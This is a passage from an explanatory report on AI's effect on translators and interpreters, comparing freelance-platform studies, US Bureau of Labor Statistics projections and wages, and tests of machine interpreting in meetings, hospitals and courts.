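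Rates in China have fallen too. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on translators' struggle to survive AI, reports that written translation now commonly pays 150 to 200 yuan per 1,000 characters, down from 350 to 500. This probably overstates the fall, since the earlier range was for high-end work in 2017. According to the article, from 2024 agencies cut rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time, stopped paying for repeated words, and switched to having people check AI drafts. Quotes of 30 to 40 yuan are now common for the simplest jobs. Some translators still do better by choosing their clients, including one who finds clients directly and accepts nothing below 250 yuan per 1,000 characters.

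These accounts come from a few people whom journalists chose to interview, and translators with a grievance may be easier to find. But the Financial Times and Huxiu report the same change on different continents, and it matches the complaints about discounted post-editing in the European surveys. The cuts are also deeper than in the 2023 estimate, which had clients paying about 60 percent of the normal price for post-edited text.

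Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping*, a reprint of the Understanding AI article, paired that estimate with a hopeful forecast from the analyst Arle Lommel. He argued that post-editing would let translators handle more words per hour and might even raise their incomes in the long run. He also said that many clients used the discount to have more text translated. The article added that agencies could probably get away with less skilled translators for such work, because these clients cared less about quality. That point has held up better than his income forecast. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and that people with less skill and experience are taking their place.

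### Weak demand, work off the platforms and cheap jobs

The end of the pandemic boom could also explain the falls. The Online Labour Index, which covers all kinds of freelance work, fell 22 percent from its peak of 171.5 in May 2020 to 133, according to the Gig Economy Data Hub's *Online Labour Index*. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that if economic shocks explain part of the fall in exposed work, the overall decline is hard to interpret. This is a strong objection to using the raw index, or interviews, as evidence of AI's effect. The translators in Huxiu's report blame foreign companies' retreat from China as well as AI.

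The objection has less force against the studies with comparison groups, because a general slump would also have reduced those groups' work. A slump confined to translation could still distort the results. The 2023 Hollywood strike, for example, cut subtitling but not construction design. However, a shock like that wouldn't explain why business writing fell by a similar amount on the same platform in the same months. The Google Translate study provides the best evidence against the objection, because it covers 2016 and 2017, years before the pandemic, and compares translators with other translators on the same platform.

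Clients may also have moved work off the platforms, hiring translators directly to avoid the fee, but this probably explains little of the fall. Web developers' clients could do the same, yet web developers' work on the platform grew. In the ELIS survey, direct clients' share of European freelancers' business barely rose in 2024. The data are weaker on translators who found other work. Qiao and colleagues counted only translation jobs, which made up 64.5 percent of the jobs that translators accepted, so a translator who switched to language teaching on the same site would appear to have lost income.

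The most serious objection to applying these results to the whole profession is that they come from cheap work. Online marketplaces were already at the low-paid end of the trade in 2017. In Qiao and colleagues' full sample, translators earned an average of $112 a month from translation on the platform, counting months with no work. For most of them it was a side income, and a 30 percent fall from the average would be about $33 a month. A hospital that needs an accurate consent form has more to lose from a bad translation than an online shop does, and is less likely to switch to ChatGPT.

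Fabian Stephany of Oxford University argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026) that AI threatens freelancers who sell standard skills, while those with complex expertise adapt. On this view, freelance platforms show what happens to standard translation everywhere, but not how much of the translation sold outside the platforms is standard.

### How the scores and the translators did

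Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, came closest to testing an exposure score directly. They sorted all the jobs on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023 into submarkets and used a language-model version of Felten's score to decide which submarkets ChatGPT should affect. Demand in those submarkets fell relative to the others. The number of freelancers bidding fell by less, so the remaining jobs attracted more bids on average.

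The score therefore correctly predicted the direction of change for exposed work as a group, but not what freelancers would do next. Many moved into programming because ChatGPT made it easier to write code and programming jobs paid an average of $345, compared with $239 for other jobs. Freelancers with better ratings and higher earnings per bid were the most likely to move. AI can thus make one occupation more crowded by driving people out of another, which a list of tasks won't show.

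For translation, the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues also had the direction right, but they came too late to count as a forecast for freelance platforms. Translators in Qiao and colleagues' sample were already getting fewer jobs in January 2023, two months before the ratings appeared. Frey and Osborne published early enough but rated translation safer than most occupations. None of the scores predicted how large the fall would be. Eloundou and colleagues' figure of 76.5 percent of tasks would have been far too high as an estimate of lost work, since the studies of translators found falls of 5 to 50 percent.

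Translators' numerical forecasts were less accurate about the direction of change. In early 2023, when jobs on the platform were already declining, more European freelancers expected work and prices to rise that year than to fall. These freelancers were not the same group as those on the platform, and many worked mainly for agencies, where the fall may have come later. But they were also wrong about their own market.

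Translators predicted how AI would reduce their work and pay better than the scores did. They had named post-editing and its lower rates as the main change, and agencies later cut those rates by half or more in the cases the Financial Times reported. On platforms, most of the loss came from clients who stopped ordering, which translators had said much less about. The two kinds of loss may converge, as the Financial Times also reports that more companies are dropping the human check altogether because they are satisfied with the machine's translation.

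The evidence is mixed on translators' forecast that beginners would suffer most and experienced people would keep their work. Qiao and colleagues split translators by the number of translation jobs they had done before ChatGPT. Those above the median lost about 14 percent of their jobs, and those below it lost about 4 percent. Experience may have stopped being an advantage once ChatGPT could produce good translations for anyone, or experienced translators may have expected the decline and left. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites similar research on freelancers in exposed occupations, which found that experienced, top-rated people did no better than others.

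But Qiao and colleagues excluded everyone who hadn't accepted a job before November 2022, so their data can't show whether newcomers still get a first job. Huxiu reports that few do in China, where clients now want translators with years of projects behind them and the cheap jobs that used to give beginners that experience have lost most of their value.

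## US jobs and wages for translators against the official projections

Freelance platforms sell mostly cheap translation, and their records leave out people who work for hospitals, courts, schools and agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the whole US occupation. It has also forecast the number of interpreters and translators ten years ahead, every two years until 2018 and every year since. Each forecast gives a number for a specific year, so anyone can check it against the later count.

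The bureau's economists project employment by estimating how fast each industry will grow and how its mix of occupations will change. If they expect hospitals to grow by 10 percent and keep the same mix, they forecast 10 percent more hospital interpreters. Translation software affects the forecast only through the mix, for example if publishers need fewer translators for the same number of books. A projection can therefore be wrong simply because an industry grew more slowly than expected.

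### Projections that have run their ten years

Interpreters and translators held 50,900 US jobs in 2008, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 62,200 by 2018. It then forecast 42 percent growth between 2010 and 2020. Its highest forecast was 46 percent growth between 2012 and 2022, which made interpreters and translators the fifth fastest-growing occupation in the country in *Table 4. Fastest growing occupations, 2012 and projected 2022*. NYU's *U.S. Department of Labor Statistics Show Promising Growth for Translation Interpreting* (2017) cited the 2014 forecast of 29 percent growth to prospective students as a sign of a bright future.

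The later counts also come from the bureau, mostly through other publications. *A Look at Data on Changes in our Profession*, from NAJIT, the US association of court interpreters and translators, reports the 2019 count. Truity's *Interpreter or Translator* reports the 2021 count, Slator reports the 2022 count, and O*NET's *Colorado Employment Trends* reports the national count for 2024. The 2018 figure is an estimate based on the 49 percent growth since 2008 that Michigan Public reported.

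| Projection | Jobs at start | Jobs projected | Later count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 50,900 | 62,200 | about 75,800 | 18% too low |
| 2010–20 | 58,400 | 83,000 | 77,400 (2019), 69,400 (2021) | 7% to 20% too high |
| 2012–22 | 63,600 | 92,900 | 68,700 | 35% too high |
| 2014–24 | 61,000 | 78,500 | 75,300 | 4% too high |

The bureau got the direction right each time, but this is weak evidence of skill because an occupation usually grows over a decade. A harder test compares its projections with a forecast of no change. The bureau missed by about 13,600 jobs for 2018 and 3,200 for 2024, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 24,900 and 14,300. For 2022, the bureau did much worse than a no-change forecast, missing by 24,200 jobs instead of 5,100.

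When the Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluated its 2008–18 projections for all occupations, it found that it had correctly forecast whether an occupation would grow or decline 78 percent of the time. It had correctly forecast which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 52 percent of the time, little better than chance. Its projections were more accurate than a simple rule based on occupations' shares of employment for 413 occupations and less accurate for 324. It correctly projected that employment of translators would grow faster than average.

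### The 2016 projection

The forecast made in 2016 has one year left. Slator (2018) reports a forecast that jobs would grow 18 percent, from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. If the occupation had added the same number of jobs each year, it would have reached about 77,900 in 2024. The actual count was 75,300, about 2,600 jobs, or 3 percent, lower. The occupation had added 7,100 jobs since 2016, 73 percent of the gain expected with even growth.

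The projection missed by a small amount. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Interpreters and Translators* gives a version of the same projection with growth of 17 percent, or 11,400 jobs, which reduces the gap in 2024 to about 2,000 jobs. The bureau's count can also change by much more than that in a single year. It rose by 9,600 between 2022 and 2023.

The forecast looks worse a year later. Straight-line growth toward the projection would have meant about 79,100 jobs in 2025, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 73,900, which is 5,200, or 7 percent, fewer. The occupation would have to add 6,400 jobs in one year to reach the projected 80,300 on time.

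### From 20 percent growth to 2 percent

For several years after 2016, the bureau continued to project strong job growth. Its projection was 19 percent from 2018, according to Vault, and 24 percent from 2020, according to an American Translators Association slide. The association's careers page, *Why should you consider a career in translation or interpreting?*, quotes 20 percent for 2021 to 2031 under the words "hot career". The projection for 2022 to 2032 was 4 percent, and each one since has been 2 percent.

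This table compares the 2025 count of 73,900 jobs with a straight-line path for each of six projections that have not yet reached their end years. It leaves out the 2018 and 2020 projections because Vault and the association's slide give their growth rates but not their starting numbers of jobs.

| Projection | Jobs at start | Projected growth | Straight path for 2025 | 2025 count compared with path |
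|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 18% | 79,100 | 5,200 below |
| 2019–29 | 77,400 | 20% | 86,700 | 12,800 below |
| 2021–31 | 69,400 | 20% | 75,000 | 1,100 below |
| 2022–32 | 68,700 | 4% | 69,500 | 4,400 above |
| 2023–33 | 78,300 | 2% | 78,700 | 4,800 below |
| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 2% | 75,400 | 1,500 below |

The optimistic forecast from 2021 is almost on course, while the cautious one from 2022 has been too low. These results mostly reflect the starting counts rather than how well the bureau understood AI. The counts for 2021 and 2022 were low, so almost any later figure looks like growth, while the forecasts from 2019 and 2023 started from high counts. For an occupation this small, a single projection depends about as much on its starting year as on its growth rate.

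The 2019 forecast has done worst of the six. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a catalogue of possible harms, relied on it to contrast customer service employees with translators. The bureau expected the number of customer service employees to fall by 2029 and the number of translators to grow rapidly despite better tools, partly because of growing demand. Six years into that decade, there are 3,500 fewer translator jobs than in 2019.

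Slator noted that the bureau did not explain why its forecast had dropped to 4 percent. The new figure appeared in the first edition after ChatGPT's release, so AI is an obvious possible cause, but the bureau's comments on technology hardly changed. In 2008 it wrote that technology was "not likely to have a negative impact on employment" because it could not match professionals' work. By the 2010 edition it said only that computers could not entirely automate the jobs, and by 2016 it said this only of "many of these jobs". The current edition keeps that wording and adds a mention of AI.

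This reasoning was a poor basis for a forecast even when it was true, because post-editing can reduce the number of jobs without fully automating any of them. The bureau's other claim, that computers can't match human translators in most cases, is now out of date for many languages.

### Employees and the self-employed

The bureau's projections cover both employees and self-employed people, but not anyone who translates as a second job. Its employer survey, the source of its wage figures, covers only employees. Slator confused the two when it described the 68,700 jobs in 2022 as non-freelance and 52,160 of them as "currently filled", implying that the rest were vacancies. Most of the difference was self-employed people, who made up 21 percent of the occupation.

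Multiplying each count by its published self-employed share gives the number of self-employed workers, and the rest are employees. The shares are rounded to whole percentages, so the results could be off by a few hundred workers.

| Year | All jobs | Self-employed share | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 50,900 | 26% | 13,200 | 37,700 |
| 2010 | 58,400 | 23% | 13,400 | 45,000 |
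| 2016 | 68,200 | 22% | 15,000 | 53,200 |
| 2019 | 77,400 | 21% | 16,300 | 61,100 |
| 2022 | 68,700 | 21% | 14,400 | 54,300 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% | 25,100 | 53,200 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% | 20,700 | 53,200 |

The number of employees was the same in 2025 as in 2016, so all the growth since 2016 was among the self-employed. The jump of 9,600 jobs in 2023 was also entirely among the self-employed, whose reported number rose by three-quarters in one year while freelance work on the platforms was shrinking. Some people who had lost staff jobs may have gone freelance, but so large a change more likely comes from the difficulty of counting a small, scattered group.

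The timing of the job losses makes it hard to blame ChatGPT for them. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of employees fell by about 6,900, or 11 percent, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT was released. From 2022 to 2025, when AI translation improved fastest, it fell by about 1,100, or 2 percent. Neural machine translation could have caused the earlier fall, but so could the pandemic, which closed the schools and courts where many interpreters work.

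Some of the jobs lost since 2016 were probably interpreting jobs rather than translation jobs. Schools and colleges employed 23 percent of the occupation in 2016 and 15 percent in 2025, a drop from about 15,700 people to 11,100. These employers need people to interpret at parents' meetings and in classes with deaf students. The sector that includes translation agencies grew from about 20,500 jobs to 22,200. But agencies also supply interpreters, and the bureau gives both jobs one code, so these figures don't show how many translators there are.

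### Translators' share of US employment

The Financial Times calculated that translators and interpreters' share of all US employment has fallen by almost 20 percent from its peak. The bureau's total for the occupation fell by less than 5 percent between 2019 and 2025. The two results are compatible because the newspaper's data exclude the self-employed, and the number of employees in the occupation fell by about 13 percent over those years. If US employment as a whole grew by 7 or 8 percent in the same period, these employees' share of it fell by almost 20 percent.

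An occupation's share of employment is useful because it removes the effect of a growing economy. But the share also falls when the occupation grows more slowly than others, so a 20 percent fall in translators' share doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs.

The newspaper also found that growth in the number of translators "slowed to a crawl" around 2010, as Google Translate became popular. The bureau's projections data show a gentler slowdown. NAJIT puts the occupation at 22,000 jobs in 2002, which implies growth of about 15 percent a year up to 2008. From 2010 to 2019, the number of jobs grew by about 3 percent a year. Growth of 15 percent a year from such a small base was unlikely to last, even without Google Translate.

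### Pay above the median and below the average

According to the Financial Times, translators' typical pay is now consistently below the whole-economy average for the first time. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures seem to show the opposite, with a median of $60,170 for interpreters and translators in May 2025 against $50,980 for all workers. The newspaper probably compared typical translators' pay with the mean for all workers, the usual sense of "average".

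If five workers earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $150,000, the median is $50,000, the pay of the person in the middle. The mean is $66,000, because the highest salary pulls it up. The worker who earns $60,000 is therefore above the median and below the mean. Wages in the whole economy are skewed in the same way, so translators can also earn more than the median and less than the mean. This requires the economy-wide mean to be at least 18 percent higher than the median.

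Comparing median with median is fairer, and it also shows a decline.

| Year | Interpreters and translators | All workers | Translators' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $43,300 | $33,840 | 28% |
| 2012 | $45,430 | $34,750 | 31% |
| 2016 | $46,120 | $37,040 | 25% |
| 2018 | $49,930 | $38,640 | 29% |
| 2024 | about $59,400 | $49,500 | 20% |
| 2025 | $60,170 | $50,980 | 18% |

Slator reported the figures for 2018 and 2024. The article on 2024 gives a median of $59,940, but its hourly figure of $28.58 works out to about $59,400 for a full year. If translators' pay had risen as fast as other workers' since 2010, the median in 2025 would have been about $65,200, or $5,000 higher than it was. The Financial Times dates the start of the relative decline to about 2010, but in these medians most of it comes after 2018.

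Year-to-year changes can mislead here as well. The median wage fell by 6 percent in 2021, to $49,100, then rose by 9 percent in 2022, according to Slator.

The averages for the whole occupation hide a sharp difference between employers.

| Employer | Median pay, 2016 | Median pay, 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | $52,060 | $60,850 | 17% |
| Government | $50,880 | $74,320 | 46% |
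| Hospitals | $46,220 | $63,000 | 36% |
| Schools and colleges | $43,380 | $61,230 | 41% |
| All US workers | $37,040 | $50,980 | 38% |

Professional, scientific and technical services, the category that includes translation agencies, paid the most of the four industries in 2016 and the least in 2025. Pay there rose less than half as fast as pay for US workers generally, while pay in hospitals and schools roughly kept pace and pay in government rose faster. We would expect this pattern if machine drafts were holding down the pay of people who translate text, but had less effect on people who interpret for patients and parents.

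The figures support translators' forecast that their pay would suffer, but they don't prove it. They come from employers, who had no reason to exaggerate. However, the bureau has reworded its category of government employers since 2016, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same people. A median can also fall behind without any pay cuts, if agencies hire more low-paid telephone interpreters or lose their best-paid translators.

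### Google Translate and the jobs that never appeared

None of these series shows how many translators there would have been without machine translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to estimate this in 2025, looking back at what had happened since 2013, when Frey co-wrote a study that rated translation safer from automation than most occupations.

Researchers tracked 695 local labor markets in the United States, each roughly a city and its surroundings, from 2010, when Google released Google Translate as a phone app, to 2023. They used local Google searches to measure interest in Google Translate, as a proxy for machine translation use. The number of translators grew more slowly in areas where people took up Google Translate fastest, as would be expected if machine translation replaces translators. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the effect at 0.71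 percent less growth in translator jobs for each slight rise in use.

Small effects add up over 13 years and 695 areas. Frey's essay for Convoco estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. In the bureau's count, the occupation grew from 58,400 jobs to 78,300 over the same period, a gain of 19,900. Adding the missing jobs gives a gain of 47,900 and a total of 106,300. On this estimate, machine translation prevented more than half of the growth that would otherwise have happened. (The study may count translators differently from the bureau, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.)

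Frey also notes that the US translation industry grew by about 10 percent between 2012 and 2021, from $33.5 billion to $37 billion. The bureau's count of jobs rose by 9 percent in those years. Sales per job therefore barely changed, before adjusting for inflation, even though software let each translator handle more words. Falling prices would explain that.

Jobs that are never created are an easy loss to overlook because nobody is dismissed from them. If an agency planned to hire a second translator for its machine manuals but bought software instead, its existing translator, Helen, would have kept her work. The person it would have hired might have become a teacher, and would never receive a survey for translators. A translator in 2019 could see more colleagues than ever and reasonably conclude that the warnings had been wrong.

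The 28,000 missing jobs might also explain why the bureau's 2012 projection was so far off. It projected 92,900 jobs in 2022, and the count was 68,700. Adding 28,000 gives 96,700, so the projection might have been nearly right without machine translation. But the same adjustment makes the bureau's best forecast much less accurate. Its 2014 projection of 78,500 jobs for 2024 was only 3,200 too high, and with 28,000 more translators it would have been about 25,000 too low.

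### Could something else explain the pattern?

Areas that search for Google Translate more often differ in other ways. They may have more immigrants, students or international trade, and any of these could affect translators' jobs directly. Llanos-Paredes and Frey ran two checks for this problem.

One method was an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection to translators' jobs. In an invented example, some areas get fast mobile internet earlier because of where the masts already stood, so people there start using the app sooner for reasons unrelated to translators. Comparing areas only on the part of Google Translate use that coverage explains would then remove the influence of immigration and trade. The method works only if there is no other connection. Fast mobile internet also makes it easier to interpret by video from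 another state, so this example could fail.

They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis on cases where Google Translate should have had no effect, such as an unrelated occupation or the years before the app. An apparent effect in those cases would suggest that something else about the areas studied was responsible. Both checks supported the main result.

The study also found that better machine translation reduced demand for workers with foreign language skills across other occupations and industries, which fits the same explanation. This held for all five languages it examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German). VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), the economists' own summary, describes this as a general fall in demand for foreign languages. This evidence doesn't depend on translators being counted correctly, because it covers jobs outside the profession,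 such as a hotel receptionist who speaks German.

### Are Google searches a good measure of use?

Some people who search for Google Translate, such as students checking homework or tourists reading menus, would never have paid for a translation. If their numbers vary at random from place to place, they add noise to the comparison, and the real effect would be larger than the estimated 28,000 jobs.

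People who have the Google Translate app open it without searching for it, so areas that switched to the app early could look like light users when they were the heaviest. Searches also miss DeepL and the software that agencies use for post-editing, and that software probably affects professional translators most. From late 2022, people who start asking ChatGPT for translations may also stop searching for Google Translate, but that affects only the last year or so of the study.

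Immigration is unlikely to explain the study's finding that translator jobs grew more slowly where Google Translate use was heavier. Areas with many new immigrants probably search for Google Translate more, but they also need more interpreters in hospitals and courts, so immigration would make heavy use and job growth rise together.

Reverse causation is more worrying. If an area's translators retire or move away, residents who can't find one may search Google instead. A simple comparison of areas can't rule this out, which is one of the main reasons to use an instrumental variable.

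The hardest problem with comparing areas is that translators don't need to live near their clients. If a law firm in Denver starts using Google Translate instead of sending contracts to a translator in Miami, the translator loses work in Miami while the firm's searches appear in Denver's data, so the comparison would miss the loss. It would also miss any fall in prices that affected translators everywhere equally, as would the Danish comparison of chatbot users with non-users. Interpreters who work in person do depend on local clients, but a text translation app in the 2010s was less of a threat to them.

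Most of these problems would make the estimate too small, but reverse causation would make it too large. The study is therefore good evidence that machine translation slowed the occupation's growth, but weaker evidence that about 28,000 more jobs would have been added without it.

### The projection for 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest forecast is for 75,400 jobs in 2035, an increase of 150 a year. The count has changed by at least 1,400 in each of the past three years, so it will be a long time before anyone can tell whether the forecast was accurate or just lucky. Forecasters also disagree about the starting point. Arizona State University's careers page gives 82,040 jobs for 2025 and expects 5.1 percent growth by 2035.

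For someone choosing a degree, the number of job openings matters more than job growth. The bureau expects about 6,000 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupation. Its earlier projections were 9,200 a year for the decade from 2021, 7,500 for the decade from 2023 and 6,900 for the decade from 2024. These openings exist only if employers fill the vacancies, and an agency satisfied with machine drafts may not replace a translator who retires.

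## Did interpreting follow the same course as translation?

Exposure scores and official job counts put interpreters and translators in one occupation, so anyone relying on them would expect AI to change both jobs at about the same time. Interpreters expected it to change theirs later. A conference interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Interpreters Who Remain Silent Out of Fear of Losing a Client*. Software misses names and technical terms, and it struggles with regional accents, irony and people who talk fast or interrupt each other. It can also lag behind the speaker, and it isn't accountable for its mistakes as a professional is. Researchers can test most of these claims, but the one about accountability depends on what clients and courts will accept.

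### What live speech translation has to do

A live translation system has to recognise speech, translate it and deliver the result as a voice or subtitles while people are still talking. In most commercial systems, speech recognition software transcribes the speech and a translation model then translates the transcript, so a wrongly transcribed word becomes a mistranslation. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) describes a speaker who said "raw computing power". One system transcribed "raw" as "rule", another transcribed it as "real", and both translated the wrong word. Some newer models don't use separate steps.

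An AI system that interprets consecutively can wait for the speaker to pause, but one that interprets simultaneously has to start before the sentence is over, so it must either predict the rest or fall behind. The German sentence "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben" means "I didn't sign the contract yesterday", and the words for "not" and "signed" come at the end. A system that starts translating after "Vertrag" (contract) does so before it has received either word. Software that translates a document has the whole sentence from the start, and a post-editor can correct the result before anyone else reads it.

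A system can therefore do well on accuracy tests but badly in a meeting. Fantinuoli (2026) calls this the "accuracy illusion" in *Bridging the Usability Gap*. The paper's example is a business meeting where the software gets every figure and name right but runs two turns behind and can't identify which proposal "this proposal" refers to, so the participants give up and speak English. When speech is unclear, a system usually gives the most probable translation without warning, while an interpreter can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, also describes current systems as accurate but unable to adapt to a situation as interpreters do.

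### Conferences and meetings

Clients can already buy machine interpreting for meetings. Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting include live speech translation, and platforms that used to sell only remote human interpreting now sell machine interpreting as well.

Ding, who teaches at a US graduate school that trains interpreters, compared five such products with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All of them interpreted two recordings from English into Chinese: a speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Two experienced raters counted major errors, which distort or lose a key message, and treated five minor errors as one major error. The table shows the two best systems, which Ding calls B and E.

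| Recording | System B: errors | System B beat | System E: errors | System E beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, part 1 | 7.0 | 22 of 26 people | 8.8 | 19 of 26 |
| Speech, part 2 | 7.0 | 21 of 26 | 10.8 | 16 of 26 |
| Interview, part 1 | 14.4 | 3 of 26 | 15.6 | 2 of 26 |
| Interview, part 2 | 17.4 | 6 of 26 | 14.4 | 10 of 26 |

Professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1 errors on the two parts of the interview. The two weakest systems did worse than every human on all four recordings.

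People and machines made different mistakes. On the second part of the speech, the eight best interpreters left out an average of about ten small details or list items each, while system B left out none. But system B made four major errors of meaning, while the interpreters averaged 1.2. Ding points out that an omission only leaves listeners knowing less, but they have no way to notice a wrong statement in fluent Chinese.

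In the interview, Amodei said of AI's progress that "that march has just been constant", and four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. None of the systems distinguished between the speakers. When a guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all", system B merged the two remarks into a sentence thanking the host for not making the guest attend in person. Speech recognition caused 80 percent of system B's major errors in speeches but only 18 percent in the interview, so improving it would help most with speeches.

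The test has several weaknesses. Ding used one speaker for each kind of talk, and the interview was faster, so the lack of a script may not explain the whole difference. Both speakers had standard native accents, which made the task easier for the machines. The interpreters received no preparation material. Ding did not score delay or voice, since most of the systems produced only text. Ding was also one of the two raters, although both raters scored the machine output mixed with human transcripts and without labels.

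Machines did much worse in earlier tests. For *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (2026), Korybski, Figiel and colleagues staged a live event in Warsaw in June 2025, with a lecture in English and an introduction and questions in Polish. In samples totalling 2,073 words, two interpreters accredited by the European Union made 11 errors, two final-year students made 27, and the two commercial systems made 53 and 51. One system read a punctuation mark aloud as "dot", and the other changed a grieving mother from "she" to "he" in the middle of a sentence. These counts weight trivial and serious errors equally, but Korybski and colleagues judged that a larger share of the machines' errors changed the meaning.

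The World Health Organization (WHO) tested machine interpreting on recordings from its 2024 assembly, chosen for features such as accents, speed and acronyms. According to Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, the average score across WHO's six official languages was 46 percent, and only one of 90 segments reached the 75 percent pass mark. Delays reached 32 seconds, or about 75 words at a speaking rate of 140 words a minute. WHO recommended the technology only for internal meetings where staff know the languages spoken. Its own interpreters and translators, who had an interest in the result, helped grade the test.

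These tests show that AI was worse at interpreting speech than at translating text, but they used different languages and scoring methods, so they can't show how fast the technology is improving. In 2025 the best AI model matched or beat the human translation in most language pairs at the annual machine translation contest, while the Warsaw systems made almost five times as many errors as the accredited interpreters.

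### Hospitals and clinics

Clinicians often turn to AI because interpreters are scarce, late or expensive, according to a 2026 review, *Beyond translation*. Nearly half of the medical practices surveyed for a 2025 report by the interpreting company Boostlingo sometimes had no qualified interpreter available, according to Maryland's office for deaf and hard-of-hearing people (ODHH). An app used in those situations doesn't take work from an interpreter.

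Google Translate's voice mode made clinically significant errors in 28 of 84 translations, compared with 4 of 84 for trained interpreters, in a test reported in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026). The team took 14 passages from recordings of real appointments, keeping the doctors' "ums", and tested them in six languages. A researcher read the passages into the app, while interpreters worked from the recordings. Other professionals translated the results back into English without seeing the original, and a clinician who didn't know which version was which judged whether the mistakes mattered medically. In one case "sciatica" became "cyst". The app's error rate was 14.3 percent for Spanish and Vietnamese but 42.9 percent for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

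The interpreters in this test had taken only four-week courses, and none held national certification. But the passages averaged 79 words, probably more than most doctors would say to an app at once, so the test may have made the app look worse than it is in practice.

AI did much better in a test with clean speech and a common language pair. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app developed by their own university in Houston. English and Spanish speakers acted out scripted ear, nose and throat appointments, and nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters from 1 to 5. The app scored 4.70 for conveying the meaning, against 4.82 for the interpreters, and 4.75 for medical terms, against 4.81. Singh and colleagues decided in advance that the app would pass a measure if it scored within 0.30 points of the interpreters,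 allowing for the margin of error. It passed on meaning, terminology and completeness and failed on the other nine measures. The largest gap was in fluency, at 3.72 against 4.86. Some clinicians may have recognised the synthetic voice and marked it down.

### Courts

Braun and Singureanu, of the University of Surrey, tested machine interpreting between English and Romanian in mock trials. Their score starts at 100 and falls with the number of errors per 100 words, with more weight on serious ones. The machine scored 93.6 for simultaneous interpreting into Romanian, 91.1 for consecutive interpreting into Romanian, and 87.6 for consecutive interpreting into English. Professional conference interpreters scored about 98 in a different study that used different speeches.

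The lowest of these scores may matter most in an English court, because it covers what a Romanian-speaking defendant or witness tells the judge. The system also made serious errors when translating from English into Romanian. In its version of the presumption of innocence, the defendant was not guilty until "the evidence pleases you", and it left out the question "Where had you been earlier that day?" Software that grades translations missed some of these errors. One program gave 92 out of 100 to a translation that turned "You may read it" into "Maybe you read it".

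### Rules that require a qualified interpreter

US law protects some interpreting work even where a machine might be good enough. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits discrimination in health care. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) completed the current rules under it in April 2024, and they cover virtually every organisation in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group.

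Federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR in mid-2026, still required providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient is entitled to interpreting. HHS explains in a letter to providers that the interpreter must have proven ability in both languages and can work on site or remotely. A separate clause requires a qualified human translator to check machine translations of text that is critical, for example to a patient's rights.

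A legal overview, Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, concludes that AI may assist with language services but can't in practice replace a qualified person where the law requires meaningful access. It also calls the federal framework ambiguous and notes that state rules vary. Under the Court Interpreters Act of 1978, federal judges must use certified interpreters in cases the government brings, or otherwise qualified ones if no certified interpreter is reasonably available.

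The rules don't keep AI out of medicine. Feinberg and colleagues report that free and volunteer clinics commonly use Google Translate. But patients can use the rules as grounds for a complaint. HHS (2026) announced in April that it had resolved two complaints from deaf patients who said providers had denied them effective communication. Providers may have to supply a sign language interpreter in such cases.

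Speech translation can't replace sign language interpreters, because software would have to read hands and faces instead of sound. The main problem in sign language interpreting is a shortage of interpreters. Maryland ODHH reports growing demand from video relay services, in which an interpreter signs on screen to a deaf caller and speaks to the other person on the line. In a 2025 survey in Michigan, nearly a quarter of interpreters expected to leave the field within ten years. Spoken-language interpreters are ageing, at least in California, where 32 percent of court interpreters were over 65. A shortage protects the jobs of the interpreters who remain, but it also gives courts and hospitals a reason to try AI.

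### LanguageLine's telephone interpreters

LanguageLine Solutions supplies interpreters by phone and video to hospitals, courts and government agencies. Its article *AI Interpreting* recommends AI for structured, low-risk requests such as "I need a blanket" and people for complex calls. It warns that a simple call can quickly become serious, such as when a caller mentions that their father seems tired and hasn't eaten much. The company told NPR that it was testing AI on routine tasks that its interpreters rarely handle, and that it didn't aim to cut jobs.

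Its interpreters kept their jobs, but their working conditions got worse. Thompson (2026) interviewed half a dozen of them for *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, published in September. They blamed NiCE, an AI scheduling program that the company introduced in 2025. Sara Ramirez, a part-time Spanish interpreter, used to have a few minutes between calls and a break in the middle of her shift. After the change, she had as little as 15 seconds between calls at busy times, the time of her break varied, and entire shifts disappeared at short notice. Karolina Yermak, a Russian interpreter, told Thompson that the pace wears interpreters out and leads to errors late in a shift.

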